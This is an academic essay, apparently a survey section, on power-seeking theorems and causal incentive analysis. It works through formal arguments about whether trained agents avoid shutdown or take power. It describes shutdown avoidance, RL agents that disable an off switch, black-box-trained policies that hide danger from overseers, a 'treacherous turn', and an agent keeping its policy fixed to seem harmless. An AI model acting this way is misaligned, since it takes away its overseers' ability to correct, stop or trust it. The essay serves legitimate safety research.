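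The reward function in the theorems is the agent's goal, but in many training methods a reward is a number that determines how far to adjust a network's parameters after an action. If a robot gets a reward each time it stacks a box, training strengthens whatever computations led it to stack the box. Those computations may represent boxes and shelves without representing the reward. Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar distinction between what training optimises a system to do and what the system optimises for.

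According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with the essay and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Reward is clearly the target for a program that plans by searching for actions with a high predicted reward. For other trained systems, the theorems can apply only if R stands for a goal the system has learned, which may differ from the reward its engineers chose. "Most" would then have to mean most of the goals that training could produce.

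In his note, Turner was less critical of the follow-up work on retargetability, which he said treated reward functions more realistically. But in that work, Turner and Tadepalli still count permutations of a parameter, regardless of which parameters engineers are likely to choose.

### Goals that are compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to count learned goals instead. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, and represent it as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited during training. For an agent trained on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the end, the set includes reward functions that reward reaching the coin and others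 that reward reaching the end of the level.

The theorem concerns a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or do something else. None of the states it could reach from there appeared in training, so its training record doesn't determine what rewards a goal compatible with that record assigns to them. Shutting down brings one last reward. Other states are recurrent, meaning the agent can follow a policy that is certain to keep returning to them, collecting their reward each time.

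Suppose, for illustration, that a goal gives a reward of 10 for shutting down and 3 for each step in a state that the agent can enter immediately and never leave, with a discount rate γ of 0.6. Staying in that state is worth 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 25 and shutting down is worth 3, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swap changes rewards only for states outside the training data, so Krakovna and Kramar count the new goal as training-compatible too.

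If n recurrent states allow such a swap, every goal that favours shutdown can be turned into n different goals that favour avoiding it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that, leaving ties aside, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or 90 per cent if there are nine such states. The number n depends on how patient the agent is. If it takes ten extra steps to reach a state where the agent can stay, that state counts only if γ is above about 0.84.

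Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- training picks this goal at random from the compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the discount rate is high;
- the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent that receives a negative reward at every step has a reason to shut down. Suppose shutting down is worth −3, the other state is worth −2 per step, and γ is 0.5. Staying in the other state forever is then worth −4, so the agent shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth −2 and staying is worth −6, so the agent shuts down again. Designers do use negative rewards. For example, the CliffWorld grid gave its agent a reward of −1 for almost every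 step.

The proof also seems to need a condition that is missing from the list. Suppose the agent could have pressed a button during training that led to the new situation, but never did. A goal that makes the new situation very rewarding would have made pressing the button the best action, so that goal doesn't fit the training record. A swap can therefore remove a goal from the compatible set. This problem doesn't arise if no action available in training leads to the new situation, as when engineers move the agent to a different environment.

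The agent also still has to choose optimally, but for its learned goal rather than the engineers' reward, and in a situation unlike any it has met.

### Whether training picks goals at random

Most of the argument depends on a goal being chosen at random. We can test the same assumption on a simpler case, a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 new photographs, and all of them are compatible with the labels in its training data. If training picked one at random, the classifier would do no better than a coin flip. Working classifiers do much better, so training must strongly favour some compatible labellings over others, and it may also favour some compatible goals over others.

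The argument can survive a moderate bias. Suppose training is at most w times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as it is to produce any one of the goals we get from it by swapping. Since the n swaps never produce the same goal twice,

P(avoids shutdown) / P(shuts down) ≥ n / w.

If n is 1,000 and w is 10, the odds of avoiding shutdown are at least 100 to 1. If w is 1,000 or more, the inequality no longer shows that avoiding shutdown is the more likely result. The theorem doesn't limit w, and engineers who train a system to accept shutdown are trying to make w large.

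Thorstad (2026) argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from permutations of its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most permutations of his values rank a crime highest. But he was never likely to end up with those values, and lengthening the list of possible crimes hardly changes that. In the inequality, w grows along with n.

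A defender of the theorem could reply that Thorstad learned his values in a world with old ladies and streets, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's agent faces a situation its training never covered. Thorstad accepts that goals can generalise badly, but he expects the problem to shrink as systems train on a wider range of situations, and he notes that many known examples come from very simple systems. The two sides disagree about how values learned in one setting carry over to another, and counting permutations can't settle that.

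### What the goals range over

The goals discussed so far assign value to states, but the utility functions in Shah's construction assign value to whole histories, including the agent's own actions. With goals like these, the tendency to avoid shutdown can disappear.

A hypothetical robot makes three choices. It first chooses whether to shut down or stay on. If it stays on, two choices between left and right take it to one of four rooms. If it shuts down, it still formally chooses left or right twice, because agents in a Markov decision process choose an action at every step, but these choices have no effect. In this example, everything the utility function can distinguish gets an independent random value from the same continuous distribution.

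| What utility depends on | Possibilities after shutting down | Possibilities after staying on | Chance that shutting down is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Everything the robot observes | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Everything the robot observes and does | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

In the third row, as many histories begin with shutdown as don't. Relabelling turns one group into the other, so the permutation argument works equally well in both directions and gives neither choice an advantage. Eight utility functions each reward one complete history of this robot and nothing else, as in Shah's construction, and four of them favour shutting down.

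The result depends on counting the idle choices. If a robot that is off makes no choices, shutdown is a single history again, and its chance of being best returns to 1/5.

Probably nobody would want a system that cares whether it "chose" left or right while switched off, and training is unlikely to produce one. That is a reason to restrict the goals to states or observations, but the restriction is then an assumption about which goals count, much like the one that keeps measures of goal-directedness from giving every deterministic policy the maximum score. It also excludes some goals that people might want a system to have. "Do what the off switch tells you" is a rule about conduct, and a utility function over final states can't express it unless the final state records what the system did. Turner and Tadepalli's Montezuma's Revenge example had already shown that attaching rewards to moves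 instead of outcomes can reverse the tendency to seek power.

### From keeping options to taking power

Even if trained systems usually avoided shutdown, they wouldn't necessarily take power from people. In a Markov decision process, people are part of the environment, and an agent's POWER depends only on what the agent could achieve. Someone who learns a second language gains power in this sense without taking any from their neighbours.

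Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Some means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

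His own example is money, which would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. So the first claim doesn't establish the second, and a mild pursuit of money or power falls far short of the third. Warnings of catastrophe require the third claim, whereas the theorems by Turner and colleagues concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

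One reply is that an agent can't reliably avoid shutdown while people are able to switch it off, so it would have to take that ability away from them. Thorstad allows that the argument would work if the agent saw disempowering humanity as necessary for its survival, but he thinks someone has to show that it would. An agent might instead survive by copying itself to another computer, for example, or by persuading people that it is useful.

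Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to the third claim with their toy universe, in which the agent burns the cells where people live. Thorstad objects that this conclusion comes from the trade-offs they assume between the agent's values, and that instrumental convergence adds little.

The prediction about shutdown also depends on how many shutdown states the model has, and Thorstad asks whether engineers could take advantage of this. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the reasoning of the 2021 paper, most agents would choose to go there. If Dreamland had 97 states and there were three other places to settle, a patient agent with independent random rewards would prefer to end up in Dreamland about 97 per cent of the time.

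Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the agents would go, the threat is easy to fix. If they would see that all the dreams are much the same, then the number of states in a region doesn't predict what an agent will prefer, and the original argument about shutdown also loses its support. Most readers will choose the second option, since having 97 kinds of sheep doesn't help an agent that wants to cure a disease. A defender of the theorem can respond by counting only differences that are likely to matter to the agent's goals, but this again requires a judgement about which goals matter.

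### Gallow and Tarsney on random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are selected at random. Gallow finds that a rational agent would still be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and that preserve its present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open.

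The table illustrates each bias with outcomes whose utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely.

| Bias | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving less to chance | two certain outcomes, or a fair lottery between two others | each certain outcome is best in 35% of draws, the lottery in 29% |
| Preserving desires | before picking one of two outcomes, keep present desires or swap them for unrelated ones | an average utility of 0.67 by present desires, compared with 0.50 |
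| Keeping options open | one fixed outcome, or a later choice between two others | the later choice is better in 67% of draws |

The lottery does worse because averaging two outcomes makes an extremely good result less likely, and the best of three options is usually one with an extreme value.

Gallow's strongest point is that none of these biases is towards disempowering people. As Thorstad summarises him, getting rid of humans could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. Wanting more choices is also different from wanting those choices to be as secure as possible, and the second desire is the one that might lead an agent to eliminate every potential rival.

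One answer to Gallow is that an agent could control people without getting rid of them, and so keep most of the options they provide. It would lose the option of dealing with people who are free to refuse, though it might regain that option by giving up control later. This is close to the case where Tarsney expects convergent power-seeking to be most predictive, in which an agent has a chance of gaining near-absolute power, which closes off very few options.

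The appeal of such a chance depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that success would let the agent choose among 99 outcomes and failure would leave it with one, shutdown. With random utilities of the same kind, the best of k outcomes is worth k/(k + 1) on average. Averaged over goals, an agent that already has three outcomes available should make the attempt if its chance of success is above 51 per cent. With nine outcomes available, the threshold rises to 82 per cent. But an individual agent whose favourite outcome is already within reach has no reason to gamble unless success is certain.

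Tarsney does not try to defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous. Thorstad would object that an agent with random goals is the wrong model. Most people would not want to rule the world even if they could, because they care about how it would affect others. Applying Tarsney's result to an AI system would require evidence that the system lacks any similar concern for others.

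### Evidence from behaviour

Thorstad offers some evidence that language models do have such a concern. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more drug trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this aim. It listed sensible research strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it rejected the idea and said its goal would be to save lives. He concludes that a system with this much moral understanding is less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

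GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what a system would do, because it came from a single conversation in which the model had no tools, no task to finish and nobody about to switch it off. A model can describe the right choice in conversation and make a different one during a long task. The coding tests in *Corrigibility Transformation* are more relevant, but they used models trained to have no reason to resist shutdown.

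Behavioural tests can't prove or refute the theorems, which are statements about every permutation of a reward function. A model that disabled its off switch might be imitating stories about AI, or it might have learned that unfinished tasks earn no reward. A model that let people switch it off might have one of the minority of goals that favour shutdown. To find out whether the theorems describe a given system, researchers could keep its environment fixed, assign it many unrelated goals and record how often it avoids shutdown. If it rarely avoided shutdown, the system would fail to meet one of the theorems' assumptions, perhaps because it isn't good enough at pursuing new goals or values obedience more than any goal it is assigned.

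To someone deciding whether to deploy a system, how it behaves matters more than why, because a program that sabotages its off switch is dangerous even if most reward functions would have led it to do something else.

### What became of the dispute over default power-seeking

Turner and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the tendency to seek power comes from symmetries in the environment and requires no human-like drive. This settled one part of the dispute, because some people had suspected that the fear of power-seeking machines merely projects human ambition onto them. Thorstad's objections do not refute the proofs.

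The disagreement over what happens "by default" became one about which goals training is likely to produce. Shah had pointed out that Omohundro's argument starts with a system that already has goals, and so does Krakovna and Kramar's. Someone who doubts that training produces goals about the state of the world, or who expects it to favour goals that allow shutdown, can accept every theorem and still expect trained systems to be harmless. Experiments on training could help to answer this new question.

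POWER measures what one agent could achieve, so the theorems do not address whether AI systems would take power from people. A definition that addressed this question would also have to measure what everyone else could still achieve after that agent acted.

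## How the definitions were received, corrected and used

On the forums, new definitions of agency rarely replaced old ones. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues listed seven earlier characterisations of agents, three of them from forum posts of the previous two years, and then added their own. By contrast, most of the formal papers on incentives identified a fault in an earlier definition and proposed a fix.

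### The record of corrections

In 2020, Carey and colleagues objected that, under the 2019 definitions, agents could have incentives to do things they were unable to do, and introduced control incentives and response incentives. A year later the group renamed the control incentive an "instrumental control incentive". *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* explains that the new name excludes control that arises as a side effect. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues showed that one influence diagram could describe two systems with different incentives. In 2024, Ward and colleagues corrected Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, and Carey's thesis added impact incentives to cover side effects.

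The 2020 paper illustrates one correction with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online, knowing that some students may fall ill and miss it. Under the 2019 definitions, the lecturer has an incentive both to observe the illness and to intervene on it, because knowing about it or preventing it would help. Under the 2020 definitions, the lecturer has neither incentive, because they can't observe the illness or prevent it.

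The group also built on the graphical test for value of information, which was already well known in decision analysis. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that the test is complete.

*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* ends with a list of unfinished work, some of which has since been done. The researchers wanted a clearer account of what makes a variable a decision or a utility, and the 2022 algorithm provides one. They also wanted to cover influence that arises as a side effect, which Carey's impact incentives do. Their plan to extend the incentive concepts to several decisions and several agents is only partly complete. Carey describes his results on value of information in harder decision problems as one step towards a complete test, and in 2022 Kenton and colleagues still had no multi-agent version of the instrumental control incentive.

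Precise definitions can still change by accident when someone restates them. The 2021 definition of an instrumental control incentive compares expected utilities given what the agent has observed. An appendix to Ward and colleagues' paper restates it without that condition, and the two versions can disagree. As an illustration, suppose an agent observes one of two equally likely situations, and the same action is best in both. If variable X took the value it would have had after the other action, the agent's utility would rise from 2 to 3 in one situation and fall from 1 to 0 in the other. The average is 1.5 either way, so there is no incentive on X under the restated definition, but there is one under the original. This mismatch takes only a little arithmetic to find and fix, which makes it much easier to resolve than one between two forum posts that use the word "trying" differently.

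Formal definitions of agency and goal-directedness have multiplied, much as the informal ones did. MacDermott, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later developed maximum entropy goal-directedness, which gives a different result for thermostats than the 2022 definition. Everitt, also a co-author, later helped develop a measure that separates goal-directedness from ability. These measures are for different questions, and none has replaced the others.

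### Testing a prediction about off switches

Most of the work on incentives consists of theorems and worked examples. Carey states that his thesis includes no experiments on AI systems. One exception is "How RL Agents Behave when their Actions are Modified" (2021), in which Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt used influence diagrams to analyse what learning algorithms do when a person can override their actions.

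Suppose a robot must pass a point where someone switches it off half the time. It scores 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if it is switched off. It could disable the switch first, which lowers its score by 1. It then scores 10 − 1 = 9, compared with an average of 5 if it leaves the switch alone.

Some algorithms don't take the interruptions into account, though. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, as if nobody could override it. SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the next action instead. Its "virtual" version uses the action the robot chose, and its "empirical" version uses the action taken after any override. Black-box methods, such as evolutionary strategies, score whole policies by their results.

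| Algorithm | Value of leaving the switch | Value of disabling it | Disables the switch | Hides its policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | no | no |
| Virtual SARSA | 10 | 9 | no | no |
| Empirical SARSA | 5 | 9 | yes | no |
| Black-box optimisation | 5 | 9 | yes | yes |

The last column matters if overseers examine a system's plans to decide whether to interrupt it. A black-box method can then find policies that score well because overseers don't recognise them as dangerous.

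According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Langlois and Everitt verified these results in small simulated environments. In one, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before it could be deployed. The black-box methods produced something like a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well only until it is deployed.

Kenton and colleagues later corrected the diagram behind this analysis. Langlois and Everitt had drawn the robot's policy as an ordinary decision, with an arrow into it from the rule for overriding actions. A reader could take the arrow to mean that the robot sees each override before it acts. In the corrected version, the policy is a mechanism variable, and the arrow shows only that the policy adapts to the rule. The correction doesn't change the experimental results, because the algorithms' behavior doesn't depend on the diagram. The diagram was useful for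 explaining why the algorithms differ, and the correction makes that explanation clearer.

### Software and applications

The group also released PyCID, a Python library for analysing influence diagrams. Users specify a model and can then compute its optimal policies, its equilibria and the effects of interventions, and check variables for incentives. The features announced in 2021 include ready-made and randomly generated diagrams, but no way to infer from data which variables are decisions, so users have to label the variables themselves.

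PyCID also handles diagrams with several agents. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a shop that sets a price without knowing how much a customer wants the product. The customer might threaten to buy only at half price, but the threat isn't credible, because a customer who really wants the product would be better off paying full price than leaving without it. A multi-agent diagram represents the customer's choice as a smaller game within the larger one, which lets the analyst rule out the threat. A conventional game tree doesn't isolate that choice, because the customer doesn't know how much stock the shop has.

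By 2021, other research groups had used influence diagrams to study whether unambitious agents would try to escape confinement, how to learn a reward function that an agent can't influence, and how to make agents indifferent to human intervention. But when Kenton and colleagues wrote that their findings cast doubt on graphical incentive analysis, they listed six papers that had applied it, and Everitt had co-written four of them. The other two were an analysis of unambitious agents by Michael Cohen and co-authors and a study of recommender systems that tamper with their users, by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

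Later papers continue to apply the definitions. Carey and Everitt use the same kind of diagram in their work on shutdown, and *MONA* uses the test for instrumental control incentives to analyse a training method. Both start from a graph the researchers drew themselves.

Kenton and colleagues also suggested a use outside AI safety. Many machine learning methods assume independent causal mechanisms, so they may be unreliable on data from systems that contain agents, such as sociological data or records of a program that was still learning. The researchers hope their algorithm could identify where the assumption fails, and so show when these methods are safe to use. They did not test this use.

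### Running the algorithm on a trained system

*Discovering Agents* works through small example models by reasoning and does not report running its algorithm on a trained network. It says someone could carry out the algorithm "in principle and under some assumptions".

A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' forum post asked about running time, worried that the time needed to work out causal graphs would discourage adoption. Zachary Kenton gave a rough estimate of O(N²) for N variables and suggested that an investigator could merge variables if this took too long.

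The estimate leaves out how much computation each experiment takes. A model with 100 object-level variables also has 100 mechanism variables, which makes 39,800 ordered pairs to test. Suppose only one of the 100 object-level variables is a decision, made by a program that adapts only through retraining. Finding the arrows into its policy takes at least 100 training runs, one as a baseline and one for each of the other 99 mechanisms. The tests for terminal edges would take more runs. This may be practical for a small simulated agent, but not for a large language model. Merging variables would reduce the number of runs but could change the labels.

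The paper says that, when choosing variables, an investigator should know exactly how to measure and set each one, including the mechanisms. For the content recommender, that would mean measuring a user's opinions and changing how people's opinions respond to posts. Nobody has a reliable way to change that response outside a simulation.

The closest work on larger systems is Ward and colleagues' tests of intention in game-playing agents and GPT-4. These tests require far fewer experiments than discovering the whole graph would, because the researchers choose which outcome to test.

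### How the forum writers responded

The formal papers cite the forum writers far more often than those writers appear to have responded to the papers. Kenton and colleagues called Flint's proposal insightful but incomplete, found Ngo's notion of goal-directedness much stronger than their own, and said that their definition closely matched Garrabrant's. Everitt wrote two of the five comments on the Alignment Forum version of their post, and Kenton wrote one. The other two came from Carey, who worked with Everitt on the incentive papers, and from the commenter who asked about cost. Flint, Ngo, Garrabrant, Shah, Christiano and Wentworth did not comment there, though they may have accepted the definition or discussed it elsewhere.

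The thread does not show whether the 2022 paper's answer to Christiano's actor-critic example satisfied him. Outside criticism also shaped the group's plans in 2021, when *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* listed issues raised by Armstrong and Gorman among the limitations the group intended to analyse.

Shah went furthest towards adopting formal versions of these ideas. After arguing in 2018 that coherence theorems don't imply goals, he co-wrote the theorems on power-seeking, the 2025 measure of goal-directedness and *MONA*. He didn't have to accept the 2022 definition of an agent for any of this work.

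At least five other forum posts, including surveys of work on technical alignment and agent foundations, link to the post on *Discovering Agents*. In 2023, the researchers, by then calling themselves the Causal Incentives Working Group, explained their results in a forum sequence, "Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI". In the post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues argued that incentives help predict a system's behaviour without a full understanding of its internal workings, and that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

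Formal definitions did make some forum conversations more productive. Under *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a commenter, Vanessa, asked whether every multi-agent model has a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no agent relies on threats it wouldn't carry out. An author replied that it does if each agent can coordinate its own decisions using a shared random bit. Without that, an equilibrium is guaranteed if the agents remember their earlier decisions and information, but not in general. Another commenter, Ilya, recommended papers on policies that act along only some causal paths. One was relevant to a rather different project, and the author who replied called this "the benefit of speaking the same language". Carey's question about whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy didn't get such a definite answer.

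### Conceptual clarity or a working procedure

Everitt called practical algorithms "almost irrelevant" because other concepts in AI safety, including influence, response, incentives and agency, build on causality. He saw the main aim as clarifying how these concepts relate and working out what follows.

The record partly supports him. Kenton and colleagues found the problems with the recommender and the actor-critic diagram by thinking through what the experiments would show, without running any. But their forum post also promised "an extra layer of assurance" against modelling mistakes, and an imagined experiment gives no more assurance than the guess about its result. Engineers can reliably guess whether a prediction model fitted to past users would change if those users had behaved differently, but they have much less reason to trust a guess about how a large network would adapt to an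 unfamiliar change.

Carey also thought the definition brought some conceptual clarity, but he concluded that "we don't really have any full procedure" for identifying agents. He and Everitt differed mainly over what could come next. Everitt hoped to develop his notion of "proper agents", while Carey was not sure a formal answer was possible. Carey's thesis has the more modest goal of making questions about AI safety more precise and providing specifications that designers could use.

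### Whether to formalise early

John Wentworth argued in "Why Agent Foundations?", a 2022 forum post, that a definition used in alignment must still work when a powerful system optimises against it. One of his examples is a device that leaks radio signals. Its designers ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret signal, but a clever listener can still learn something from it. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks the square of that number. The correlation is zero, yet a listener who receives a 0 knows that the secret is 0. Mutual information measures every kind of statistical dependence, so if the designers had ensured that it was zero instead, even a clever listener could have learned nothing about the secret from the leak.

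The test for instrumental control incentives partly meets this standard. If no path runs from the decision through a variable to the utility, the agent cannot gain utility by influencing that variable, however capable it is. But this holds only if the graph is right, and a more capable agent is more likely to find an influence that the modeller left out. The 2022 definition of an agent meets the standard less well. A system with a reason to seem harmless could keep its policy fixed while experimenters changed its environment, and the algorithm would then classify it as a non-agent, like the rock. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that agents respond optimally to every intervention.

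The 2019 incentive definitions are the best evidence that formalising a concept early can lock in the wrong one. Their graphical tests were proved sound and complete, but those proofs don't show that the definitions capture the intended concept. Several analyses of fairness and AI safety had used the definitions before Carey and colleagues published their objection. Theorems and software also make people more likely to study the problems they cover. The incentive tests work best for a single decision by a single agent, but many of the worries on the forums concern systems that act over long periods among other agents.

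The best reply is that the 2019 definition was precise enough for Carey and colleagues to show its mistake with the example of a chess opponent's resignation. A vague phrase such as "what the agent wants to control" would not have allowed such a clear counterexample. The correction also took little work, because the old theorems remained true once the group returned to the names "value of control" and "value of information".

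Carey's thesis describes a similar precedent in fairness research. Some of the earliest definitions considered only the statistics of decisions. Demographic parity, for example, requires a system to approve the same share of each group. Researchers later proposed counterfactual fairness, and then versions that rule out causal influence only along certain paths. The early definitions gave researchers something definite to improve on.

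This reply is strongest when people agree about the test case, as they do that a chess program can't make its opponent resign at will. A definition that doesn't account for this needs repair. But people disagree about whether a spinal reflex is a policy, so a formal definition of agency could be wrong about reflexes without anyone being able to show it.
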